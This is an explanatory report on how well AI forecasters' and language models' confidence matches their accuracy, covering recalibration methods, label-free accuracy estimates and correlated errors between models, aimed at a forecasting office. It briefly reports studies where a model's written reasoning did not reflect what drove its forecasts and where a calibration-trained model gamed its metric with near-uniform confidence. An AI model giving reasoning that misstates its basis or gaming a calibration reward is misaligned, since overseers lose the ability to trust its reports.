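Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. The six sets of questions ranged from science trivia to logic problems from a law-school admission test. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap depends heavily on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident on the logic problems, where they got 59% right, and mostly underconfident on the science trivia and on reading comprehension, where they did well. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people, which they call the "hard-easy effect".

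LifeEval is a test built to study difficulty on its own. A model is given a person's sex and current age, and it must predict their age at death and give the probability that the prediction is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables provide the true probability. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%.

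Michael and colleagues explain the effect by saying that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and so responds less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. Suppose the confidence of the office's forecaster moves half as far as its accuracy:

$$\text{confidence} = 40\% + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

On the old questions, accuracy and confidence are both 80%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated overall. If accuracy on the new questions is 60%, confidence falls only to 70%. That drop is a useful warning, but confidence has fallen only half as much as accuracy. An office that knew this ratio could correct for it, which is a reason to compare confidence with accuracy separately on the easiest and hardest topics in the old record.

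Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their average confidence was 53.5% against a true figure of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. However, LifeEval makes this relatively easy because the difficulty is visible in the question, since one year is a narrower target than 20. The researchers suggest that AI systems also face "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that they lack without any sign that something is missing. These are likely to be a bigger problem when an event has no precedent.

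Results on forecasting questions are similar. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, which takes its questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on real events. Five models answered 300 yes/no questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Since 40% resolved "yes", always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

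| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident, and their confidence was least trustworthy when it was highest. A calibrated forecaster who is more than 90% confident would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

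Nel also reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. This conclusion looks unreliable. Each model was supposed to give the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a probability below 50% only once. It had apparently given its confidence in its own answer, so the ECE calculation treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Every other model except Claude shows a milder version of the same mismatch. The figures in the table are more reliable because they compare confidence in the chosen answer with whether that answer was right, and GPT-5.2 does not stand out on them. The office should check its own records for this mismatch before calculating anything from them.

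A separate program that predicts whether an AI system will succeed can have the same problem when the system is new to it. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, audited a program that reads the first steps of an AI agent's attempt at a software task and predicts whether the attempt will succeed, so that users can stop it early. Using 4,989 attempts by ten agents at 500 tasks, Cao trained the program on nine agents and tested it on the tenth, holding out each agent in turn. Cao counted a prediction once the program's confidence reached 95%.

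Averaged over all the agents, confidence was 2 points too high for predictions of success and 11 points too high for predictions of failure. Part of the error came from label shift, because agents succeed at different rates. Adjusting for each agent's success rate cut the error for predictions of failure to 4 points, but the adjustment used the outcomes that the program was supposed to predict.

Some individual errors were much larger. When the program predicted success for GPT-5 mini, it was 97% confident on average and right 78% of the time. About 14 points of that 19-point gap remained after the adjustment, and the error persisted when Cao changed the group of training agents, split the tasks in half and moved the 95% threshold. Predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar error of about 11 points. Most agents had smaller errors, and Cao could not reproduce either of these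 two on a second set of tasks. The audit therefore doesn't show that confidence generally becomes unreliable on a new agent. But someone who saw only the average for predicted successes would have had little warning about GPT-5 mini, and the office's 40 questions could be a similar exception.

### Other ways to measure a model's confidence

The figures given so far for language models are for stated confidence, the number a model writes in its answer. Researchers also estimate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the agreement between its repeated answers, and the activity inside the network.

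Token probability is how likely the model was to write "Yes" rather than "No", or "C" rather than "B". It is a poor guide once a model has reasoned in writing. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be C", then "C" is almost certain to come next, whether or not it is right. Michael and colleagues found that, for three models, token probabilities were higher than stated confidence and often slightly less well calibrated. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, found a bigger difference in calibration on forecasting questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.265 with token probabilities and 0.119 with stated confidence.

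Agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence and average token probability on difficult competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on mathematics. The model's stated confidence averaged 96%, but only 43% of its answers were right. In a separate run without stated confidence, 47% were right, average token probability was 67% and average agreement was 58%. Agreement was therefore the closest to the model's actual accuracy, and it was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.94, compared with about 0.87 or 0.88 for the other two measures and 0.5 for guessing.

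How often a model's repeated answers agree also depends on how randomly it is set to pick words. When Sarfati and colleagues varied this setting in Eternis-Forecaster, accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50% over most of the range, but the share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%. Repeated answers also come from a single model, so an error learned in training can produce the same wrong answer every time. The networks in an ensemble share training data too, but each learned from it separately. Disagreement is therefore a better reason for doubt than agreement is for trust. A separate test is whether the model's answers to different questions are logically consistent.

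The fourth measure uses a probe, a small program trained on marked answers to estimate whether a model's answer is right from its internal activations (the numbers the model computes while working on an answer). On questions like those in its training, Sarfati and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence. When Eternis-Forecaster stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 for both, so the probe improved only calibration. For two general-purpose models, probes cut the ECE from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

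The same study suggests that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether its stated confidence is justified, because the reasoning may have had little influence on that confidence. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the material given to the forecaster. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five points, and in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. When they made a larger version of the forecaster answer immediately, without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, with almost the same confidence.

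### Which repairs survive a change of domain

Researchers have proposed many ways to correct overconfidence, and most of them work on questions like those used to fit them. The office needs to know whether they also work on other kinds of questions. In this research, "out of distribution" usually means a different benchmark with known answers. A model moved from mathematics to trivia still faces kinds of questions that people have asked and answered many times. Events with no precedent are a bigger change, so a method that fails these tests is unlikely to help with the 40 questions, and passing them doesn't guarantee that it will.

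Recalibrating a model's confidence with a fixed formula is unreliable when the formula was fitted to a different kind of data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature scaling on four fairly small language models answering multiple-choice exam questions. When the temperature was fitted to similar exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.06 for all four models. When it was fitted to a general collection of instructions and answers, the ECE fell for two models, from 0.34 to 0.27 and from 0.11 to 0.06, but rose for the other two, from 0.18 to 0.25 and from 0.06 to 0.10.

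*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet anyone who looked at the questions could predict its mistakes. No formula that uses only the stated confidence can separate the questions it gets wrong from the rest, because the model states 80% for both. If theHTML-free share of questions that cause this confusion rises from 20% to 60%, accuracy falls to 40% while the model still states 80%.

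Dey and colleagues propose fitting the correction on the new questions, using a probe's estimates in place of the missing answers. They prove that this works if the probe's errors cancel out among answers with the same stated confidence. But if the probe's estimates are all ten points too high, the corrected confidence will be too, however many unanswered questions the office collects.

Dai and colleagues tested recalibration on real forecasts. They fitted two standard corrections to questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability into a new one, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never slopes downwards. They also trained a calibrator of their own, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. They then applied all three to later questions from the same sites and to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. These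 are the results for forecasts by Qwen3-32B, with a version of that model retrained for forecasting in the last row:

| Forecasts | ECE, familiar sites | ECE, Kalshi | Brier score, familiar sites | Brier score, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
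| After the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.133 | 0.228 |
| Model retrained for forecasting | 0.046 | 0.159 | 0.137 | 0.258 |

Both standard corrections improved calibration on the familiar sites but made it worse on Kalshi. The retrained model had the same problem, and its Brier score on Kalshi was worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

A change in how often events happen is probably part of the reason. On the familiar sites, Platt scaling gave four models of differing skill almost the same accuracy, about 83%. We would expect this if about 83% of the questions resolved the same way, presumably "no", and the correction had learned to shift forecasts toward that answer. In Nel's full collection of Kalshi questions, 42% resolved "yes", so the same shift would have made forecasts worse there.

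The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that reads both the question and the first forecast, so it can correct different kinds of question differently. It produces a distribution over possible probabilities, made up of several Beta distributions, instead of a single probability. A Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points, so Beta(3, 2) represents much more doubt about the forecast.

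A calibrator cannot learn this difference from outcomes alone, because each event either happens or doesn't, once, and both distributions give it a 60% chance. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained their calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. On later questions from the familiar sites, wider distributions went with larger errors. Width was a better warning of error than variation between repeated forecasts, which was in turn better than a model's stated confidence in its own forecast. Stated confidence was barely related to the errors.

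The calibrator improved the calibration of forecasts on Kalshi but barely changed their accuracy, which rose from 60.5% to 60.9%. The questions were also not very unfamiliar, because Kalshi covers many of the same subjects as Polymarket and the team left out sports, weather and cryptocurrency.

Developers can also train the model itself to state better probabilities. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, did this with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly rewards a model for good answers. Besides a reward for being right, their model earns

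$$1 - (p - c)^2,$$

where $p$ is its stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so honest confidence earns the most. The model also states a confidence before it starts to reason, and the target for that is its success rate over several attempts at the problem. If it solves a problem in six attempts out of eight, the target is 75% before reasoning, and either 100% or 0% after each attempt.

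All the training used mathematics problems. The researchers then tested the model on GPQA (advanced science questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions, of which it got only 5% right). These are the ECEs of the confidence stated after reasoning, for the smaller of their two models:

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
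| CALIBER with the two targets swapped | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

The calibration reward helped in every domain, including those not covered in training. But the expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA was still about ten times that on mathematics. With 5% of answers right, an ECE of 0.296 suggests an average confidence of around 35%.

For the middle row, the researchers swapped the targets for confidence before and after reasoning. The swapped version was slightly better calibrated than the unswapped one on mathematics but much worse on SimpleQA, so a test on familiar questions would have led them to choose the wrong version.

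Another method in the same comparison, applied to the larger model, had an ECE of only 0.023 on mathematics, but its AUROC was 0.51. The model had learned to give nearly the same confidence every time, close to its average accuracy on mathematics. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.756. The office can guard against uniform confidence of this kind by checking, on its old questions, that the forecaster's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

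Ni and colleagues keep confidence estimation separate from the model's other abilities. While the model trains on mathematics, a small companion network learns from the model's activations and the grades on its answers. They report that the companion network's advantage over training with a calibration reward grew when they moved from mathematics to factual questions.

Probes carry over only partly to unfamiliar questions. Sarfati and colleagues tested theirs on two sources of news questions unlike those in its training. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for stated confidence. The probe's error on the Al Jazeera questions was three times its error on familiar ones. On competition mathematics, a probe trained on easier problems clearly beat the alternatives for an ordinary model. For a model already trained with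 a calibration reward, the probe was better at ranking answers but slightly worse calibrated than recalibrated stated confidence.

If the office rents its forecaster from a company, it can't use most of these repairs, because it can neither retrain the model nor read its activations. It could train a small calibrator that takes the questions as input, but it has only 400 resolved questions, about a twentieth of the 7,824 that Dai and colleagues used for training. That leaves simple recalibration, which has the worst record in new domains.

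Recalibration is also particularly risky for events that have never occurred. Suppose the forecaster gives each of the 40 events a 1% chance, and the office applies a temperature of 2 because the forecaster was overconfident on elections and share prices. Each 1% becomes 9%, and the expected number of events rises from 0.4 to nearly 4. The correction might be right, but nothing in the old record supports it. The office would do better to keep the original forecasts, treat their confidence as unverified, and look elsewhere for evidence of their accuracy.

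## Estimating accuracy from questions without answers

Confidence can be unreliable on single questions and still carry information about a whole batch. If the office's forecaster averaged 83% confidence on its old questions and averages 69% on a new set, the new set is probably harder, even if neither figure is well calibrated. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate accuracy from signs like this before any question resolves. Each requires assuming that something stays the same between the old questions and the new, because unanswered questions alone don't determine accuracy.

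### Four estimates from the same confidences

Here are a forecaster's confidences on ten past questions, of which it got eight right, and on ten new ones:

| Questions | Confidence in the favoured answer (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten past | 97, 95, 93, 90, 88, 85, 80, 75, 65, 60 | 82.8% |
| Ten new | 93, 86, 78, 72, 68, 66, 62, 58, 55, 52 | 69.0% |

The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the new questions, 69%. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this on networks that label photographs and found it too optimistic. They proposed the difference of confidences, which subtracts the fall in confidence from past accuracy:

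$$80\% - (82.8\% - 69.0\%) = 66.2\%.$$

This removes any overconfidence that is the same in both batches, here 2.8 points, but not overconfidence that grows as questions get harder, which is the usual pattern. Guillory and colleagues also fitted a version to other batches with known answers, to estimate how much accuracy changes with each point of confidence. If accuracy in those batches had fallen two points for every one-point fall in confidence, the estimate here would be 80% − 27.6% = 52.4%.

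Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, counts confident answers instead of averaging confidence. The office picks a cut-off so that the share of past answers above it equals past accuracy. Eight of the ten past answers were right and eight have a confidence above 70%, so a cut-off of 70% works. Only four of the ten new answers are above it, so the estimated accuracy is 40%.

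This method assumes that there are as many wrong answers above the cut-off as right answers below it, in which case the errors cancel out and the estimate is exact. The choice of cut-off makes these numbers equal on the past questions, but not necessarily on the new ones. It looks doubtful that they are equal here, because six of the new answers are below the cut-off and some of those are probably right.

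Yes/no questions make the problem worse. Suppose the new batch asked about ten fair coin tosses, and the office gave each answer a confidence of 50%. None reaches the cut-off, so the method predicts that every answer will be wrong, when about half will be right. An accuracy estimate of 40% on yes/no questions implies that the office would do better by reversing every answer. Most of Garg and colleagues' tests used images with many possible labels, where an unsure answer can easily be wrong far more than half the time.

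The office can also reweight its past questions, as it did earlier by topic, but this time by confidence. For this it has to know which past answers were wrong. Say they were the ones at 88% and 60%. Above 70%, then, seven of eight past answers were right (87.5%), and below it one of two (50%). The new batch has four answers in the upper group and six in the lower, which gives

$$0.4 \times 87.5\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 65\%.$$

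This estimate is correct if answers with a given confidence are right as often as they were on the past questions. But the lower group has 60% of the weight and contains only two past questions. The estimate would have been 40% if both mistakes had been in that group and 90% if both had been in the upper group.

| Method | What has to hold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence matches accuracy on the new questions | 69% |
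| Difference of confidences | The gap between confidence and accuracy is unchanged | 66% |
| Reweighting by confidence | Accuracy at each level of confidence is unchanged | 65% |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | Wrong answers above the cut-off still balance right answers below it | 40% |

All four estimates are below 80%, so the office has a reason to rely on the forecaster less than before. The true figure could easily be outside the range from 40% to 69%, which is not a margin of error. The estimates follow from different assumptions, so the office should ask which assumption is most plausible rather than average the four. It can get some idea by treating one of its old topics as unresolved and comparing each estimate with the known result. In this example, the coin-toss problem is a good reason to discount the 40%. But confidence usually falls too little on harder questions, so the three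 higher figures are probably optimistic. If a plan would fail badly at an accuracy of 55%, the office shouldn't adopt it on the basis of these estimates.

Ten questions are also far too few in practice. Any cut-off between 65% and 75% matches the past accuracy, but moving it within that range can change the estimate from 60% to 30%. Even if the office knew that the forecaster was right 66% of the time on such questions, the forecaster would often get anywhere from five to eight out of ten right.

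### How the estimates performed on images and text

Guillory and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on newly collected photographs, video frames, artistic renditions and sketches. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average. General measures of the distance between two sets of images, such as the Fréchet distance, did not predict these drops reliably. The fitted version of the difference of confidences, trained only on artificially distorted images, cut the prediction error by 46%.

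In 2022 Garg and colleagues compared their threshold method with the earlier ones on a wider range of shifts. Besides ImageNet they used small images (CIFAR), handwritten digits, satellite and cell images, product reviews and online comments. They also used four collections called BREEDS, where some tests introduce kinds of object that were missing from training, much as a network that learned "dog" from some breeds might have to recognise others. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points of accuracy, after temperature scaling on familiar data:

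| Test | Reweighting | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted images | 10.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17 (BREEDS), same kinds | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17 (BREEDS), new kinds | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
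| Nonliving-26 (BREEDS), new kinds | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method's errors were typically two to four times smaller than those of the earlier methods, but a later method has since improved on it. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported errors of 2 to 3 points on distorted images, where the threshold method was off by about 5. The newer method measures how far the probabilities for the new batch would have to move to match the past frequencies of each answer. It therefore requires those frequencies to stay the same, which the office can't assume about an event that has never happened. It also worked best with at least 2,000 new examples.

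The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to the office. When the kinds of object were new, every method did much worse, and even the best was off by 11 points in one row and 18 in the other. Fitting the difference of confidences to shifts among familiar kinds helped only partly. On Living-17, it reduced the error on new kinds from 24 points to 13, while the threshold method had an error of 10 without such fitting.

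Garg and colleagues also describe a simple case in which their method must fail. A program relies on two clues, one that always indicates the right answer and one that only tends to go with it. The threshold estimate stays accurate when the second clue becomes less reliable. But if the first clue also becomes weaker, so that fewer cases are clear-cut, the estimate can be too high.

### Comparing separately trained models

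The disagreement column in the table comes from a method that compares two networks' answers instead of using their stated confidence. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network twice on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting values. They then counted how often the two networks gave different answers to new images. The disagreement rate could in principle be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but in their experiments it was close to the error rate.

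They proved that this follows if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. Suppose a share $p$ of those runs would answer "yes" to a certain kind of question, and such questions resolve "yes" with probability $r$. Two runs picked at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a single run is wrong with probability

$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r.$$

If $r = p$, the error rate equals the disagreement rate. For example, if 70% of runs answer "yes", both are 42%. But if only 40% of these questions resolve "yes", a run is wrong 54% of the time, while the disagreement rate is still 42%.

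So the method replaces an assumption about one forecaster's calibration with one about a group's. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that the group's calibration can worsen as disagreement rises, when the estimate is most needed. Checking that calibration on new data also requires answers. When Jiang and colleagues moved networks between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the equality held approximately for most moves if the networks had first trained on ImageNet. It failed for moves from photographs to cartoons and for moves between photographs and sketches in either direction.

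The two models also have to be different enough. When Lu and colleagues started both networks from the same pretrained weights, as most people now do, disagreement between the networks badly underestimated their error. On a smaller version of ImageNet, the estimates were off by 34 points on average.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without requiring it to equal accuracy. They built on earlier work by Miller and colleagues, who had plotted many models' accuracy on familiar images against their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. On many datasets the points formed almost a straight line, once both accuracies were converted with the function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve:

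$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can estimate a model's accuracy on the new questions from its accuracy on the old ones, but fitting them this way requires answers to the new questions. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks lies on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no answers, so one can give both sets of questions to several networks, calculate how often each pair agrees on each set, and fit a line through those points. That line then converts each network's accuracy on the old questions into an estimate for the new ones. For images with artificial fog, the agreement line had $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$, so a network that was right on 80% of the ordinary images should be right on about 69% of the foggy ones. The line fitted with the true answers gives 68%.

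Users of this procedure can tell when to distrust its estimate by checking whether agreement is scattered, because agreement fell on a line where accuracy did and was scattered where accuracy was. On images of cancer tissue, for instance, a line explained only about a quarter of the variation in either. A refined version of the procedure, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, was usually off by about two points or less where the line held, and by about five points on the tissue images and on photographs from wildlife cameras. The threshold method was off by 12 points on both.

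The office could try this with several AI forecasters of different ability, provided they can answer the 400 old questions without knowing the outcomes. It would need a large batch of new questions, because with only 40, chance gives each pair's agreement a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Most of the evidence for this method comes from networks that label images, and the matching lines did not appear for other kinds of program, such as random forests.

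### When success on familiar questions predicts failure

An upward-sloping line would at least justify choosing the forecaster with the best record, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the line can slope downwards. In one experiment, networks classified handwritten digits as below five or not. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour partly gave away the answer, deliberately mislabelled some of the training images, and trained each network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and answer. The networks that did better on familiar digits also did better on the altered ones when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were.

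The same thing happened with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where the misleading clue was the region of the world. The effect required both the misleading clue and wrong labels. Without the wrong labels, the relation stayed positive. It also stayed positive, though weaker, when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

They argue that a program can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the answer. Each such detail does little harm on familiar data, but if many change together in an unfavourable direction, their combined effect can outweigh the real evidence. In a simulation with noisy labels, more training data improved accuracy on familiar cases but reduced it on unfamiliar ones, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

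Sanyal and colleagues cite milder exceptions found by other researchers. In some work the relation was curved, and in two surveys it held for most datasets but not all. Baek and colleagues set negative relations aside, so it isn't clear that their agreement check would detect one.

Forecasting questions have similar flaws. Some resolve wrongly or on a technicality, and incidental features such as the wording or the source can hint at the answer. A forecaster tuned heavily on such questions might gain a few points on the office's 400 from habits that make it less accurate elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this happens with forecasting questions, but the office shouldn't use a small difference on the 400 to choose between two forecasters for the 40 questions.

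### A limit instead of an estimate

An office that worries mainly about overrating its forecaster may prefer a figure that accuracy is unlikely to fall below. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) provide one in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second program, the critic, to agree with the forecaster on old questions and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement on the new questions minus its rate on the old ones.

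The idea is to treat the critic as a possible version of the truth. The forecaster's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true answers, so its new error rate is exactly its old one plus its discrepancy with the truth. Nobody knows that discrepancy. But the critic was built to make its own discrepancy large, and the truth was not, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's is at least as large. Then

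$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} + \text{critic's discrepancy} + \text{an allowance for chance}.$$

Suppose the forecaster was wrong on 20% of the old questions, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of the old questions and 40% of the new. The discrepancy is 35 points, so the error is at most 55% before the allowance. For $n_S$ old and $n_T$ new questions, and a probability $\delta$ that chance breaks the limit, the allowance is

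$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}.$$

With 400 old questions, 40 new ones and $\delta = 1\%$, it comes to 28 points. The office could then conclude only that accuracy is at least 17%, a bound too low to be of much use.

The limit was more useful with the larger batches in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, which used 11 image datasets. For networks trained in the ordinary way, or with two of the four techniques they tried for adapting to new data, the limit avoided overstating accuracy 99% of the time, compared with 30% for the threshold method and 12% for average confidence. But its average error was 15 points, compared with 7 for the threshold method. They found that the earlier methods overstated accuracy most when true accuracy was lowest.

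The "almost" in the title refers to the assumption about the critic, which can use only simple rules. The limit fails if the truth has changed in a way that no simple rule captures. It held only 75% of the time with the other two techniques, which train a network to represent old and new images similarly, because that training also removes the differences a critic needs. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness from the assumption, which is an advantage over methods that fail without warning. But their argument that the truth seldom changes in ways simple rules can't capture relies on experience with ordinary shifts. If the office's forecaster has overlooked whatever would cause the unprecedented event, a critic using the same information may also fail to detect it.

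### Referees and repeated answers

Most of these methods use only the outputs of the model being tested or of closely related models. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate foundation model trained on a very broad collection of images and captions. The method first adjusts the foundation model's confidence to the same scale as the tested model's. It then mixes the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about each image, and uses the mixture in place of the missing answers. Finally, it scores how well the tested model's output matches the mixture and applies a cut-off chosen on past data, as in the threshold method.

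With the foundation model CLIP as the referee, the average error over 18 tests was 6.5 points. The best earlier method, a later variant of Lu and colleagues' approach, had an average error of 6.7. With SigLIP as the referee, the error was 7.3. An outside opinion therefore helped very little on average, and the difference between the two referees was larger than CLIP's advantage over the older method.

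*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes a method for language models that reason in writing. It needs little computation and no answer key. The user asks the model each question twice and notes whether the two answers match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but the share of matches among all answers with a confidence near 80% shows how consistent the model is at that level of confidence. If 65% of them match, the method lowers 80% to 65%. After that, the user needs to ask each new question only once. The average of the corrected confidences over a batch of questions is an estimate of the model's accuracy on that batch.

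This substantially improved calibration in tests with nine models on mathematics and factual questions. Zollo and colleagues also prove that, with enough questions, the corrected confidence matches the model's consistency. The corrected confidence can then differ from accuracy by at most the remaining calibration error plus the gap between consistency and accuracy. That gap cannot be measured from unanswered questions, however many there are. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, its corrected confidence on that question would be about 90%.

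### Models that are wrong together

Methods based on agreement do not distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Suppose two equally accurate forecasters agree on 82% of a batch of yes/no questions. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 18%, so each forecaster's error rate is 9% plus the share of the batch they both get wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% and each is 90% accurate. If they are both wrong on 15%, each is only 76% accurate. In the extreme case where every agreement is a shared mistake, each is 9% accurate.

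Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies, so the best available referee may make many of the same mistakes as the model it checks.

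Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers in place of the answer key. The judging model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. An office that checks its forecaster against a stronger model is therefore likely to overestimate the forecaster's accuracy.

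Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong on that legal benchmark chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in other research. But an error here is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. So even two forecasters who know nothing, and whose guesses scatter independently around 50%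 with a standard deviation of 10 points, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.96 if half the questions resolved "yes". The 0.77 is therefore compatible with shared misconceptions but doesn't prove them. Stronger evidence for them is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

The office can use its past record to find the share of questions that two forecasters both got wrong. If that share were the same on new questions, the office could work out the forecasters' average accuracy from how often they agree. The share could well be higher for an unprecedented kind of event, because models that learned from much the same text would be missing the same information.

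Suppose the forecaster gives each of the 40 events a 1% chance. The estimated accuracy is then 99% using average confidence, 96% using the difference of confidences if the old average was 82.8%, and 100% using the threshold method. Other AI forecasters would probably also answer "no" to all 40, so estimates based on agreement would be just as high. If ten of the events then happened, accuracy would be 75%. The estimates agree only because they all start from the same low probabilities, and none of them tests whether 1% was reasonable.

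## Checking forecasts against one another before outcomes are known

The office can also check its forecaster by asking it several questions whose answers are logically linked. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. Or suppose it gives a 30% chance that an event will happen by 2030 and a 25% chance that the same event will happen by 2035. Each pair contains at least one error whatever happens, so the office can detect the problem before the outcome is known.

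### The price of a contradiction

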